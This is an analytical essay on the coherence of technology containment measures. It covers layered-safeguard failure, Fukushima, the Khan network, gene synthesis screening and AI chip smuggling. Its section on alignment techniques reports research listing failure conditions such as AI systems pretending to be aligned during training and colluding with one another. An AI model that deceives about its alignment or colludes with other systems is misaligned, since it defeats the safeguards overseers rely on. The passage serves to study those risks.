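# Coherence among technology containment measures: gaps, conflicts and competing programmes

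## What is technology containment, and what would make its measures coherent?

Technology containment is the ability of a society to control, limit or stop a powerful technology at any stage, from early research to everyday use. The word took on this sense with Suleyman and Bhaskar's *The Coming Wave* (2023), a book about artificial intelligence (AI) and synthetic biology, the engineering of living things. Mustafa Suleyman co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010 and now runs Microsoft AI; Michael Bhaskar is a writer and publisher. Containment depends on many measures, including safety engineering, audits, export controls, company rules, laws and treaties. The last of the book's ten recommendations is that all of these should fit together. This coherence is hard to define, since a rule that works well alone may still leave a gap between it and another rule, or make the other rule less effective.

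### What Suleyman means by the word

In their glossary, Suleyman and Bhaskar define containment as the ability to "monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down technologies". The third chapter, which the publisher reprinted as Suleyman's *From the Page* (2025), defines it as the ability to "control, limit, and, if need be, close down technologies" during development or after release. The second definition omits monitoring, probably by accident, but monitoring matters in practice because people can't limit a use they can't see. The chapter also stretches the term to cover two quite different jobs, keeping a technology from spreading and dealing with the side effects once it has spread.

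Both definitions describe an ability, but Suleyman also uses "containment" for the means of achieving it. Suleyman (2023), in *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, calls containment "an interlocking set of technical, social, and legal mechanisms", and Suleyman (2024), in *Containment for AI*, asks for mechanisms that are "interlinked and mutually reinforcing". A country could have every mechanism on the list and still lack the ability because the mechanisms don't work together. Coherence is roughly what the mechanisms need, beyond all being in place, to produce that ability.

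Suleyman argues from history that containment needs this many mechanisms, since a single barrier will not hold for long if technologies spread by default. In the 2024 essay, he notes that Europe had one printing press in the 1440s and, fifty years later, about 1,000. Carl Benz had sold 69 cars eight years after inventing his automobile, and a little over a century later the world had more than two billion internal combustion engines. Suleyman considers nuclear weapons only a partial exception, because thousands of warheads remain in service and some states are still trying to build their own.

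The word "containment" was already associated with George F. Kennan, the American diplomat who argued early in the Cold War for containing the Soviet Union through military strength and economic and cultural pressure. Suleyman borrows the breadth of that policy, including its laws, its treaties and its reach into every part of public life, but his version has no enemy. The balance of power he wants is "not between competing actors but between humans and their tools". He also wants the technology to continue safely, whereas Kennan wanted to keep the Soviets behind their borders. The analogy is a bit awkward when it comes to coherence, because no government is responsible for containing AI in the way that one was for Kennan's policy.

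For most technology, Suleyman pictures containment as guardrails, at several levels and of several kinds, that together are strong enough to stop a runaway catastrophe. He would seal rogue malware or an engineered pathogen inside a secure environment, but he does not use "containment" to mean doing the same to an AI system.

Suleyman's later statements focus more on individual AI systems. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (November 2025), he paired containment (securing and controlling a system) with alignment (making it care enough about people not to harm them). He wrote that every laboratory and government would have to work at both forever, though he had met nobody with a reassuring account of how. In January 2026, he used "containment" to mean setting boundaries on an AI system and restricting its agency, and put this before alignment, as NDTV Profit reported in *You Can’t Steer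 Something You Can’t Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO*. He also told the news site Axios in November that companies should not build what they cannot align, according to The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026). In the book, limiting one system's agency is a single safety technique that contributes to containment, which is much broader.

### The ten steps

Suleyman thinks regulation is essential but insufficient. In the 2023 extract, he lists what it does not address: determined bad actors, accidents, the enormous financial rewards of pressing ahead, and states' strategic reasons for wanting the technology themselves. He expects any law in this area to "almost certainly leave gaps", and gives China as one example. Its government restricts civilian AI more tightly than Western governments did in 2023, but its military and security work, he writes, faces no meaningful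 barriers. His sources for this are Western defence and policy insiders, so it deserves some caution. If he is right, a single government can run two conflicting AI policies.

The book's answer is a list of ten steps that starts with engineers and widens to the general public. In *AI's Wave* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024), Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs read steps six and seven as work for states, and steps eight and nine as depending on individuals and their cultures. For most of the other steps, the task itself indicates who would carry it out.

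| Step | What it asks for | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical safety | Far more engineering work on preventing harm and keeping control | Researchers, with company and state money |
| 2. Audits | Proof that safety measures work as intended | Companies, outside testers, governments |
| 3. Choke points | Slower development, for instance through export controls on scarce inputs | Governments and key suppliers |
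| 4. Makers | Critics who build technology, and developers who put controls in from the start | Developers, and critics who join them |
| 5. Businesses | Companies whose structure ties profit to a social purpose | Founders, owners, boards |
| 6. Government | States that build technology, set standards and regulate with in-house expertise | National governments |
| 7. Alliances | Treaties, and laws that match across borders | Governments together |
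| 8. Culture | Open sharing of failures and fixes | Scientists and engineers |
| 9. Movements | Public pressure on all of the above | Citizens |
| 10. Coherence | Harmony among the other nine | Everyone above, jointly |

In the tenth step, as Mitcham and Fuchs quote it, Suleyman wants a "virtuous circle" of measures and fears a "gap-filled cacophony of competing programs". His fear is based on what he saw around him, which Business Monthly's *Mustafa Suleyman’s The Next Wave Explores How To Contain AI* (2025) reports as hundreds of scattered efforts, well-meant but ad hoc, with no overall plan. In the quoted sentence, Suleyman doesn't name anyone to make the measures work together.

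### Gaps, conflicts and competition

A *measure* is one rule, control or practice meant to reduce a risk, such as a duty to submit to audits or an export licence. A *programme* is a group of measures that one body runs. *Coherence* is a property of a whole set of measures, so nobody can judge it by looking at one measure alone. A set is coherent when its measures cover the relevant routes to harm, do not undo one another and, where possible, strengthen one another.

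An invented case shows how a set of measures can fall short. Suppose a country has 6,000 industrial wood shredders, each able to take off an arm. Dealers must see an operator's licence before selling a shredder. A licensing office tests the operators. An inspectorate visits every machine once a year to check the safety guard, and registered owners must report accidents. Each of the four measures works as its designers intended.

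Now a farmer sells his old shredder to a neighbour who has no licence. Only dealers have to check licences, so the farmer doesn't ask for one. The inspectors work from the dealers' sales records, so they visit the farmer and find an empty shed. When the neighbour gets hurt, he files no report because he isn't the registered owner. Private resale is a *gap*, a route to harm that no working measure covers. The definition includes the word "working" because the neighbour broke the licensing law, but the law didn't stop him from getting the shredder.

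A *conflict* occurs when obeying or rewarding one measure weakens another. Suppose the licensing office starts to suspend anyone who reports an accident, which seems reasonable to the office because accident-prone operators shouldn't be operating. Owners respond by reporting fewer accidents. The inspectorate had been using those reports to learn which guards work loose, so it now checks the wrong bolts. Stricter enforcement of the licence rule would make things worse, and so might a fifth measure that also relied on the reports.

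*Competition* arises when two programmes claim the same job, staff or authority and each weakens the other. Suppose the country has 40 qualified inspectors who each make 150 visits a year, enough to visit each of its 6,000 shredders once. The insurers then set up a rival scheme and hire half of the inspectors. Each scheme can now make 3,000 visits, and neither shares its list with the other. If both pick shredders at random, about 1,500 get two visits in a year and another 1,500 get none. If an inspector spots a loose guard four times out of five, the single inspectorate would have caught 80% of loose guards. With the same total number of visits, the two schemes catch 64%, because half the shredders get one visit (0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40) and a quarter get two (0.25 × 0.96 = 0.24).

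The answer reverses if the insurers train 40 new inspectors of their own, so that both schemes reach every machine. Together, the schemes then catch 96% of loose guards. This is *overlap*, where two or more measures apply to the same activity, and it is useful here as long as the inspectors don't all miss the same guards for the same reason, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Knowing that two programmes overlap therefore tells us very little about whether the second one helps. It matters more whether the new programme adds staff, authority or an independent check, or takes them from the existing one.

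*Fragmentation* is a wider condition, in which several bodies govern one issue with different members, scope or rules. If the insurers' definition of a shredder excluded machines under a certain weight, shredder safety would be fragmented, and one fewer inspector would check small machines. Like overlap, fragmentation isn't necessarily a failure, and scholars of international institutions disagree about how much harm a patchwork of bodies (a "regime complex") does.

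In his phrase about cacophony, Suleyman names gaps and competition but only implies conflict. This is unfortunate because conflict is arguably the hardest of the three to notice, since the licensing office in the example can point to a fall in reported accidents as proof of success.

### What reviewers made of the list

Reviewers have mostly liked the direction of the ten steps but doubted that anyone could carry them out. Joshua Huminski, in Diplomatic Courier's *Keeping AIs in Their Box* (2023), calls them "generally sensible". But he argues that domestic politics and strategic rivalry may leave room only for containing the damage after the event, and he sees very little chance of a global treaty on AI weapons. Captain Brad Worley of the US Air Force is harsher in Air University's review of *The Coming Wave*. He finds most of the steps "grandiose and largely unattainable" because of their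 cost and the bureaucracy they would need, though he considers them a fair start for discussion.

Mitcham and Fuchs come closer to asking how containment would work. They find many of the proposals "deeply naive and unrealistic" and single out the call for an Apollo programme on AI safety. The moon landing was a daunting problem with a clear end point, but they compare an international safety programme to lifting people out of poverty, which takes more than money and engineering. They also ask whether any nation or multilateral body could detect and prevent dangerous AI development around the world. Suleyman partly concedes this in the book, admitting that the "we" who are supposed to act do not exist as a functioning group, and he proposes to build one.

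Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025), reviewing *The Coming Wave* in the US military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, read Suleyman as resting his hopes mainly on stronger nation-states. They object that if almost anyone will eventually be able to use American or Chinese advances, no single state can contain them, and cooperation would require states to give up some sovereignty. This seems right but incomplete, since the book's seventh step does ask for treaties, and the 2024 essay calls on diplomats to "build bridges and address gaps".

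Nearly all these objections concern the feasibility of individual steps. Even Mitcham and Fuchs quote the tenth step without discussing it further. But measures can each be feasible and still be incoherent together, as the four shredder rules were. The tenth step describes the result Suleyman wants, but includes no way to tell whether a given set of measures has achieved it and no rule for deciding which measure should yield when two conflict.

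In the 2024 essay, Suleyman writes that none of the steps will be easy and that containment is "the first critical step", not a final answer to technology's problems. This partly weakens the charge of naivety. A first step can reasonably leave a good deal of engineering and diplomacy for later. It is less clear that it can leave open who settles a clash between two measures, because the bodies running them may each see nothing wrong, as when the licensing office's accident figures are falling and the inspectors have made all their visits.

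## Why can several sound safeguards fail together?

In the shredder example, two full inspection schemes caught 96% of loose guards only if their inspectors did not tend to miss the same ones. Arguments for layered safeguards often depend on a similar assumption, which is often wrong.

Suppose people make 1,000 attempts a year to buy a dangerous ingredient. Every attempt has to get past three checks: the seller looks into the buyer, a licensing office approves the sale, and customs officers inspect the parcel. Each check misses 10% of attempts. If the misses have nothing to do with one another, the seller lets 100 attempts through, the licensing office lets through 10 of those, and customs lets through 1. For N attempts and n checks that each miss a share q, the number that get through is:

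N × qⁿ = 1,000 × 0.1³ = 1

The formula assumes that every attempt faces every check, that a miss at one check doesn't make a miss at the next more likely, and that nobody behaves differently because the checks exist. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes Jonathan Bendor, a scholar of government, applying the same calculation to a car. If each of three independent brake circuits has a one-in-ten chance of failing, the driver has a one-in-a-thousand chance of having no brakes.

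The best-known illustration of this idea is the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes each protection as a slice of cheese whose holes are the conditions in which it fails. An accident normally happens only when the holes in all the slices line up. The model captures much of what engineers call defence in depth, which means stacking protections so that a system stays safe even if some of them fail.

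The Swiss cheese model is useful, but it doesn't show how often the holes line up. Safeguards with a common origin can have the same weaknesses, just as slices from the same part of a cheese have holes in the same places. The model also leaves out hazards that go around the whole stack and the ways that people who run real safeguards react to each other.

### One flaw in three checks

Now suppose all three checks look the buyer up in the same database of banned customers, and 50 of the 1,000 buyers are missing from it. Each check still misses about 100 attempts, but 50 of those are the same for all three, so about 50 attempts get through instead of 1. Testing the checks one at a time would not reveal the problem, because each would still have a 10% miss rate.

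Engineers estimate this effect with the *beta-factor model*. Beta (β) is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause it has in common with the others, so here β is 0.5:

N × [βq + ((1 − β)q)³] = 1,000 × [0.05 + 0.05³] ≈ 50

Nearly all of the total comes from βq, the shared flaw. A good fourth check that used the same database would stop only about 0.1 more attempts. A poor one that did not use the database and missed half of the attempts it checked would still cut the total to 25, so it would be far more useful.

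The beta-factor model assumes that every component fails when the common cause occurs, as PTC's manual page *Beta Factor Model* states. This assumption is often too pessimistic. Kelly and Hemphill compared several estimation methods on simulated nuclear-plant data and found the beta-factor technique conservative, meaning that it tends to overstate the risk. Suppose no names are missing from the database, but the names of 100 buyers are misspelt, so that each check misses half of them. Half of each check's misses still come from the database, but only about 13 attempts get through all three checks.

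The model can also underestimate how many attempts succeed, because it accounts only for chance encounters with the flaw. If all 1,000 buyers learned that a new company name wouldn't be in the database, all 1,000 could get through.

A single cause can disable several safeguards when something links them, such as a common design, maintenance crew or location. Two AI companies that hire the same testing contractor are linked in this way. When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) assesses a faulty component, it adjusts the probability that the same deficiency has affected identical components. According to the NRC, this potential for common-cause failure is often a substantial part of the risk it finds. The nuclear industry has studied the problem for longer than most industries, and Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* dates the first guideline on modelling it to the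 Reactor Safety Study of 1975.

### Twelve of thirteen generators

On the afternoon of 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan from the grid. The plant had thirteen emergency diesel generators for its six reactors, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The emergency generators started within about a minute, according to the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014), and the plant cooled its reactors normally for about 40 minutes.

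Engineers had designed the seawalls for a wave of 5.5 metres, and they held back the tsunami's first wave. About ten minutes later, a second wave reached 14–15 metres at its furthest point inland and left twelve of the thirteen generators unable to supply power. If each generator had had an independent one-in-ten chance of failing, the odds of losing at least twelve would have been about one in 85 billion.

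The IAEA describes several ways the single wave cut off backup power. It wrecked the seawater pumps on the shore, which the water-cooled generators needed to keep running. It also flooded generators and switchgear (the equipment that routes the power) on the lower floors. Three generators were air-cooled and did not need the pumps. Two of these, for Units 2 and 4, seem to have escaped the flooding, but their switchgear was in a basement and flooded. Only the air-cooled generator at Unit 6, in a separate building on higher ground, kept running.

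Units 1 to 5 therefore lost all their alternating current. Batteries were supposed to supply power for a while in such an emergency, but the water also reached the batteries in Units 1, 2 and 4, or their panels and connections. The operators there had no procedure for losing both alternating current and battery power, and in Units 1 and 2 they could no longer read the pressure or water level in the reactors. Workers eventually ran power from Unit 6 to Unit 5. They couldn't do the same for the other four units because the plant's power links joined units only in pairs.

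Air cooling distinguished some generators from others and would formally have counted as diversity, but at Units 2 and 4 it protected only one part of the chain between the generator and the reactor. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International argued that the plant's engineered systems had held up remarkably well, but that the single-failure criterion, which requires a plant to cope with the failure of any one component, was inadequate against a common cause as overwhelming as the tsunami.

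### Do AI alignment techniques share failure modes?

Dung and Mai ask whether AI alignment might have a similar problem. They consider a developer who uses ten techniques, each with a 10% chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if the techniques always fail together.

To see which case is closer, they compared seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them:

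- developers will not or cannot bear the cost of safety, which the field calls a "safety tax";
- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly;
- systems learn early in training to pretend that they are aligned;
- AI systems collude with one another;
- narrow training, for instance on writing insecure code, brings out bad behaviour across the board (emergent misalignment);
- judging a piece of work is not much easier than producing it;
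- a system that behaves well in training generalises dangerously to new situations.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that may defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | People rate outputs, and training favours what they rate highly | 5 |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) | An AI system does the rating, guided by written principles | 6 |
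| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable system | 6 |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue in front of a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Developers find and alter a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and answers questions without pursuing goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems, then trains them on the results | 2 |

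RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation share five failure conditions. All three fit the standard way of building AI models, in which developers train a model on a large body of data and then fine-tune it, so they inherit the same problems. They also rely on someone being able to judge the model's work. These three are also the cheaper options. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have different weaknesses, but Dung and Mai expect both to carry a high safety tax, which companies in a race have little reason to accept.

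Dangerous generalisation threatens six of the seven techniques, all except Scientist AI. Debate and representation engineering are the most promising pair, because no other condition clearly threatens both. Nobody yet knows whether the two would work well together, or whether debate works in practice.

The counts are based on arguments about the literature, not experiments, and the authors call their analysis exploratory. Some entries are debatable even by the authors' own account. For example, the table lists iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but the authors write in the accompanying discussion that it may be prone to both, which would raise its count from 2 to 4. A "failure mode" in their sense also requires only a non-negligible chance of failure, so two techniques could share one and still fail on different occasions. The analysis is a good reason to doubt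 that RLHF plus RLAIF amounts to two full layers of protection, but it can't be used to estimate β.

Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in unusual ways to a more reliable one that fails in the usual ways, which is the same result as with the poor fourth check. They leave out monitoring, safety evaluations and governance, but consider them promising additions because they are so different from the techniques in the table.

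### When another safeguard makes things worse

In the database example, a redundant check at worst wastes money. Scott Sagan (2004) went further in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, arguing that redundancy can reduce safety. He was writing after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when experts were urging Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. His three reasons for caution were shared errors, shirking and overcompensation.

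Sagan's example of a *shared error*, in the extracts that Farnam Street reprints, is a jet engine. An extra engine can keep a plane in the air when the others fail, but it can also explode and disable the others. Sagan supposes that 40% of engine failures are explosions of this kind. With an invented failure rate of 10% per engine, and a plane that can fly on one, the chance of losing all power is 10% with one engine, 8.2% with two and 11.5% with three. Sagan notes that Boeing used this sort of analysis when it gave the 777 two engines. A traitor among guards is like the exploding engine, and each new recruit increases the chance of hiring one.

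*Shirking* occurs because people, unlike generators, know they have backups. A guard who thinks a colleague will notice the intruder may pay less attention. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, gives the numbers in Sagan's illustration. One guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards are then 84% effective together, three are slightly less effective than two, and six provide no protection.

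*Overcompensation* means taking bigger risks because a safeguard seems to allow it. Sagan cites research which found that laws requiring child-proof caps on aspirin led to more child poisonings, because parents left the bottles outside the medicine cabinet. His main case is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986 after cold stiffened two rubber seals, or O-rings, in a booster joint and both failed. The second O-ring was a backup for the first. The night before the launch, four senior managers at the contractor Morton Thiokol had supported a delay because of the cold, but they changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the backup.

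This is Sagan's reading of the decision. Others blame pressure to launch or, as the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued, an engineering culture that had come to treat deviations as normal. But Sagan's reading shows how overcompensation and shared flaws can make each other worse. Suppose a government believes that only 1 in 1,000 attempts to buy the dangerous ingredient gets past its checks. It lets the trade grow twentyfold, and attempts rise with it from 1,000 to 20,000, so the government expects 20 to succeed. Because of the shared database, about 1,000 succeed, as many as if the original trade had had no checks.

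Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, replied in the same journal that no public data existed to show how strong these effects are in practice. The conclusions also depend heavily on the assumptions. If each new guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current level, instead of by 15 percentage points, the team's effectiveness peaks at about 92% with five guards and then declines slowly. If the reduction is 5%, five guards are over 99% effective.

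Bunn thinks some effects of adding guards improve security. Guards who expect to win are less likely to run away, and a larger force makes it possible to require that nobody handles a critical task alone. But he also adds to Sagan's list of problems. A site that expands its guard force quickly may overwork its existing guards, hold down pay or lower its hiring standards as it competes with other sites for recruits. Bunn cites interviews suggesting that some American plants did all three after 2001.

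Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation can show that an effect follows from certain assumptions, but not how large it is in a real guard force. Sagan's argument is best taken as a reason to check how an extra safeguard affects the existing ones. It gives no general reason to have fewer safeguards, and Bunn points out that Sagan doesn't recommend that.

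### Attempts that never meet a check

Even excellent, independent checks do nothing about an attempt that never reaches them. Go back to the three checks without the shared database, and suppose they apply only to licensed sellers, who handle 80% of the attempts. The other 20% go through private resale. If c is the coverage, the number that get through is:

N × [(1 − c) + c × q³] = 1,000 × [0.2 + 0.8 × 0.001] ≈ 201

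Only one of these successful attempts went through any checks. Adding a fourth check on the licensed sellers would stop less than one more attempt, while extending the existing three to 90% of attempts would cut the total number of successes to about 101. The formula assumes that every unchecked attempt succeeds, which is pessimistic, since some buyers will presumably fail anyway. It also assumes that buyers don't switch sellers.

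They may not. If a share d of the covered attempts move to private resale, and d is a quarter, the total becomes:

N × [(1 − c) + dc + (1 − d)c × q³] = 1,000 × [0.2 + 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.001] ≈ 401

This displacement doubles the number of successes without any check getting worse. The licensed sellers would see suspicious purchases fall from 800 to 600 and might well report the drop as progress. The formula assumes that everyone who moves succeeds and nobody gives up, so the real number of successes could be lower.

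### What a leaky measure is still worth

Still, 401 is much better than 1,000. As long as the number of attempts stays the same and each success does equal harm, displacement can erase a measure's benefit but can't make things worse than having no measure. Even a weak check that covers 80% of 1,000 attempts and misses half of those lets only 600 through, rising to 700 if a quarter of the covered buyers move outside its coverage. The objection that people will go around a control is therefore often weaker than it sounds.

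The value of stopping those 300 attempts depends on the harm. Preventing 300 wood shredder accidents would save 300 people from losing an arm. But if a single success could start a pandemic, 700 successes are hardly better than 1,000. A measure that stops only some attempts must then help in another way, and its defenders say it can, by adding cost, delay and a chance of detection.

Bunn makes a version of the cost argument. He objects to rating guards by a percentage without specifying the threat, because a larger guard force may add little against three attackers but a great deal against ten. Attackers who once needed only three people may now have to recruit and equip ten. But cost discourages people only if they can't avoid it. An extra fee at the licensed seller mostly sends buyers to private resale when that is just as cheap.

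A barrier gives guards more time to respond only if intruders reach it after triggering the alarm. Bunn says a security system must detect, delay and defeat attackers, and that even the best guards in the world can't help if the attackers finish before they arrive. Suppose guards need 15 minutes to reach a vault after an alarm, and a locked door holds intruders for 10. An identical second door between the alarm and the vault would give the guards enough time to arrive. Placing it before the alarm wouldn't help, because intruders could break through it before the guards were alerted.

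Detection is the most valuable of the three when attackers have to try repeatedly. If a check has a 10% chance of exposing a buyer at each purchase, and the buyer needs 20 purchases, the chance of escaping notice throughout is only about 12% (0.9²⁰). Repetition helps only if somebody acts on the first discovery and each purchase brings a new chance of exposure. If the buyer is missing from the shared database, checking it 20 times is no more likely to expose them than checking it once.

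## How do gaps between controls arise?

Dangerous purchases often escape every check because one rule ends before the next one begins. This happens for at least five reasons, and the country with the wood shredders could suffer from all of them:

- *A border.* The country next door sells shredders to anyone, so an unlicensed buyer drives over and brings one home.
- *A definition or threshold.* The law covers machines over 50 kilograms, and a manufacturer brings out one that weighs 49.
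- *A controlled object with an uncontrolled service.* Buying a shredder requires a licence, but hiring one for the weekend doesn't.
- *An interval between rules.* Parliament repeals the licensing law in spring and passes a new one the following year.
- *A duty that each body leaves to another.* Dealers assume that the licensing office looks out for forged licences, and the office assumes that dealers do.

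A government can close some of these gaps alone, for example by lowering its weight limit or keeping the old law in force until the new one is ready. Closing a gap at a border requires a second government, which may not care about shredders. In nuclear supply, gene synthesis and AI chips, people noticed at least part of the gap well in advance, so ignorance does not fully explain why these gaps arose.

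### Nuclear supply and the Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan built up Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme and then sold the technology abroad. In a chronology for the Carnegie Endowment, Laufer (2005) describes an international network of experts, suppliers and front companies that helped Iran, Libya, North Korea and possibly others. No investigator knew the network's full extent.

Nuclear export controls at the time were national laws, loosely coordinated. The main supplier countries agreed on lists of sensitive goods in bodies such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and each then wrote and enforced its own licensing law. A country that had never made such goods usually did not belong to these groups and might have few laws controlling their export, which was reasonable as long as nobody opened a factory there to make them.

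Khan's network took over a factory in Malaysia. Libya wanted a complete plant of 10,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* puts the number of parts at around a million. Jones (2004), in *Current and Future Challenges for Asian Nonproliferation Export Controls*, calls Malaysia's export controls rudimentary at best and notes that the parts moved through normal trade channels. The network shipped them on through a hub in Dubai. A European licensing office would have refused an export to Libya's weapons programme, but it had much less reason to refuse industrial goods for Malaysia or Dubai.

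An analysis by the Institute for Science and International Security places most of the system's problems at its margins, where new supplier countries did not take part, some members enforced the rules badly, and secret networks were hard to detect. It concludes that these problems were still large enough to threaten the whole system. This fits the coverage arithmetic, in which a small uncovered share can account for nearly all successful acquisitions.

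In Pakistan itself, the gap arose from domestic failings rather than differences between countries. The NTI, a nuclear security organisation, reports that Khan does not seem to have needed the loopholes in Pakistan's export law, because the government hardly supervised him. An aide close to President Pervez Musharraf said Khan had "a complete blank check", which would mean that Pakistan relied on him to guard the nuclear secrets he was selling. But the aide had a motive to present Khan as beyond anyone's control, and people still dispute how much the army knew.

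By 2000, American intelligence had at least partly penetrated Khan's network. Public exposure began in October 2003, when officials removed centrifuge parts from the German-owned ship BBC China at Taranto in Italy. According to RUSI, this was the fourth shipment from the Malaysian factory. Libya renounced its weapons programme that December, and its disclosures led investigators to other members of the network. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, and Musharraf pardoned him. When Norway's defence research institute reviewed the case (FFI 2007), prosecutors in eight countries outside Pakistan had charged about fifteen people with breaking export laws. The heaviest sentence was seven years in prison.

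The UN Security Council responded in April 2004 with Resolution 1540. It obliges every state, inside or outside the supplier groups, to pass and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state actors. States must also control exports, transit and trans-shipment. This directly addressed the border gap, since Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates now had the same basic duty as Germany. However, the resolution requires "appropriate effective" controls without defining them, and the committee that reviews national reports cannot punish a state for doing very little. Malaysia had little security to gain from comprehensive export controls and potentially a lot of trade to lose, and it adopted them only in 2010.

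The Proliferation Security Initiative deals with cargo that other controls have missed. The United States and ten other countries launched it in 2003, and more than 100 governments have since endorsed it. They promise to stop suspicious shipments and share information, using the legal powers they already have. The initiative has no treaty or secretariat, and it gives nobody a new right to board a foreign ship on the high seas, so cargo under the flag of an unwilling country may still get through. Governments also need to know which ship to stop. The BBC China operation is the initiative's most famous success, but the Institute for Science and International Security notes that American officials have apparently given differing accounts of whether it was part of the initiative. That makes it uncertain evidence in the initiative's favour.

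The network ran for years after American intelligence had found it, partly because the countries best placed to close the gap had little reason to pay for it. The countries that knew most also had reasons to keep quiet. FFI suggests that cooperation between investigators after the network's exposure suffered because some governments wanted to protect their intelligence sources and methods. That motive was presumably at least as strong before the exposure.

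### Gene synthesis and the missing framework

Gene synthesis companies make and ship DNA with the sequence a customer orders. Screening an order means comparing its sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is. No general federal law in the United States requires companies to do either.

*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces American policy to voluntary guidance issued in 2010 and revised in 2023. In April 2024, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued a framework that attached a condition to federal life sciences funding. Recipients would have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and benchtop machines for making them in their own laboratories, only from suppliers that met the framework's standards, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* from ASPR, the US health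 department's preparedness office.

The framework therefore bound only buyers with federal funding. A privately funded company could still order from a supplier that screened nothing. Legis1 (2026), drawing on work by the Congressional Research Service, notes that industry has partly filled this gap through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a common screening protocol. But membership is voluntary, and a supplier that stays out saves the cost of screening.

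The framework also risked a gap in screening for federally funded buyers, because each party could reasonably assume that another knew the screening worked. Suppliers declared their own compliance, buyers relied on that declaration, and the funding agency relied on the buyers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) argued that self-attestation had allowed dangerous gaps, and proposed that outsiders audit and stress-test the checks on both sequences and customers.

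President Trump's executive order of 5 May 2025 on biological research then gave OSTP 90 days, until 3 August, to revise or replace the framework, and 120 days to revise a separate policy on dual-use research, meaning research that could also serve harmful ends. Legis1 reports that in July 2026 the Congressional Research Service still could not determine whether OSTP had done either. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* page still carried the same notice of a coming revision in September 2026, more than a year after the deadline.

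It is unclear what applied in the meantime. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* describes the order as countermanding the funding requirements, while ASPR describes a framework awaiting revision. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* credits the order with speeding up the move to binding rules, because the order directed OSTP to add enforcement. These accounts can be reconciled, because the order called for a stronger rule but also unsettled the existing one. Protection may therefore be weaker while the replacement is overdue.

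Other governments have not agreed on a common screening duty either. British screening guidance from October 2024 is voluntary. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require suppliers across the EU to screen orders, but it will not be binding until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it. China's Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, regulates biotechnology research in general terms and contains no specific duty to screen DNA orders.

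| Jurisdiction | Main instrument | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2024 framework, under revision since May 2025 | At most, buyers with federal research funding |
| United Kingdom | Screening guidance of 2024 | Nobody; suppliers and buyers follow it voluntarily |
| European Union | Biotech Act, which the Commission proposed in 2025 | Suppliers, once the Act becomes law |
| China | Biosecurity Law of 2021 | Biotechnology researchers generally, with no specific screening duty |

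DNA is easy to send by post, so a law that binds only American suppliers would not cover orders from foreign suppliers. A condition on American buyers covers their orders from any country. Using both would work better than using either alone.

This gap was already known. Officials wrote the 2010 guidance because they saw the danger, and in June 2026 an open letter asked US lawmakers to make screening and record-keeping mandatory. According to GEN (2026), a biotechnology news outlet, the signatories included life scientists, technologists, security experts and former White House officials, and the heads of the major AI laboratories also supported screening. The gap seems to have persisted mainly because of timing rather than opposition, since the government unsettled one framework before it had another and Congress had not created a duty that would survive the change.

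### AI chips: buying and smuggling

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which chips need an export licence, largely by how powerful they are. Nvidia, the main supplier, responded to the limits by designing a weaker chip, the H20. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before BIS began requiring a licence for them in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Nvidia broke no rule. Any threshold leaves some products permitted, and the government may later decide that it no longer wants to permit them.

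Closing that route increased the reward for using another. More than $1 billion in AI chips reached China illegally between April and July 2025, according to a Financial Times investigation that Epoch AI cites. The United States lifted the H20 restriction in July and demand on the grey market seemed to fall, though China then restricted H20 imports itself. In December, Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the more powerful H200. BIS began considering licences case by case in January 2026. The Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the new rule could permit exports of up to one million chips. Smuggling therefore depends partly on what Chinese companies can buy legally, which changed several times within a year.

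The best estimate of total smuggling, from the research organisation Epoch AI, has a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The median would be about a third of China's total AI computing power.

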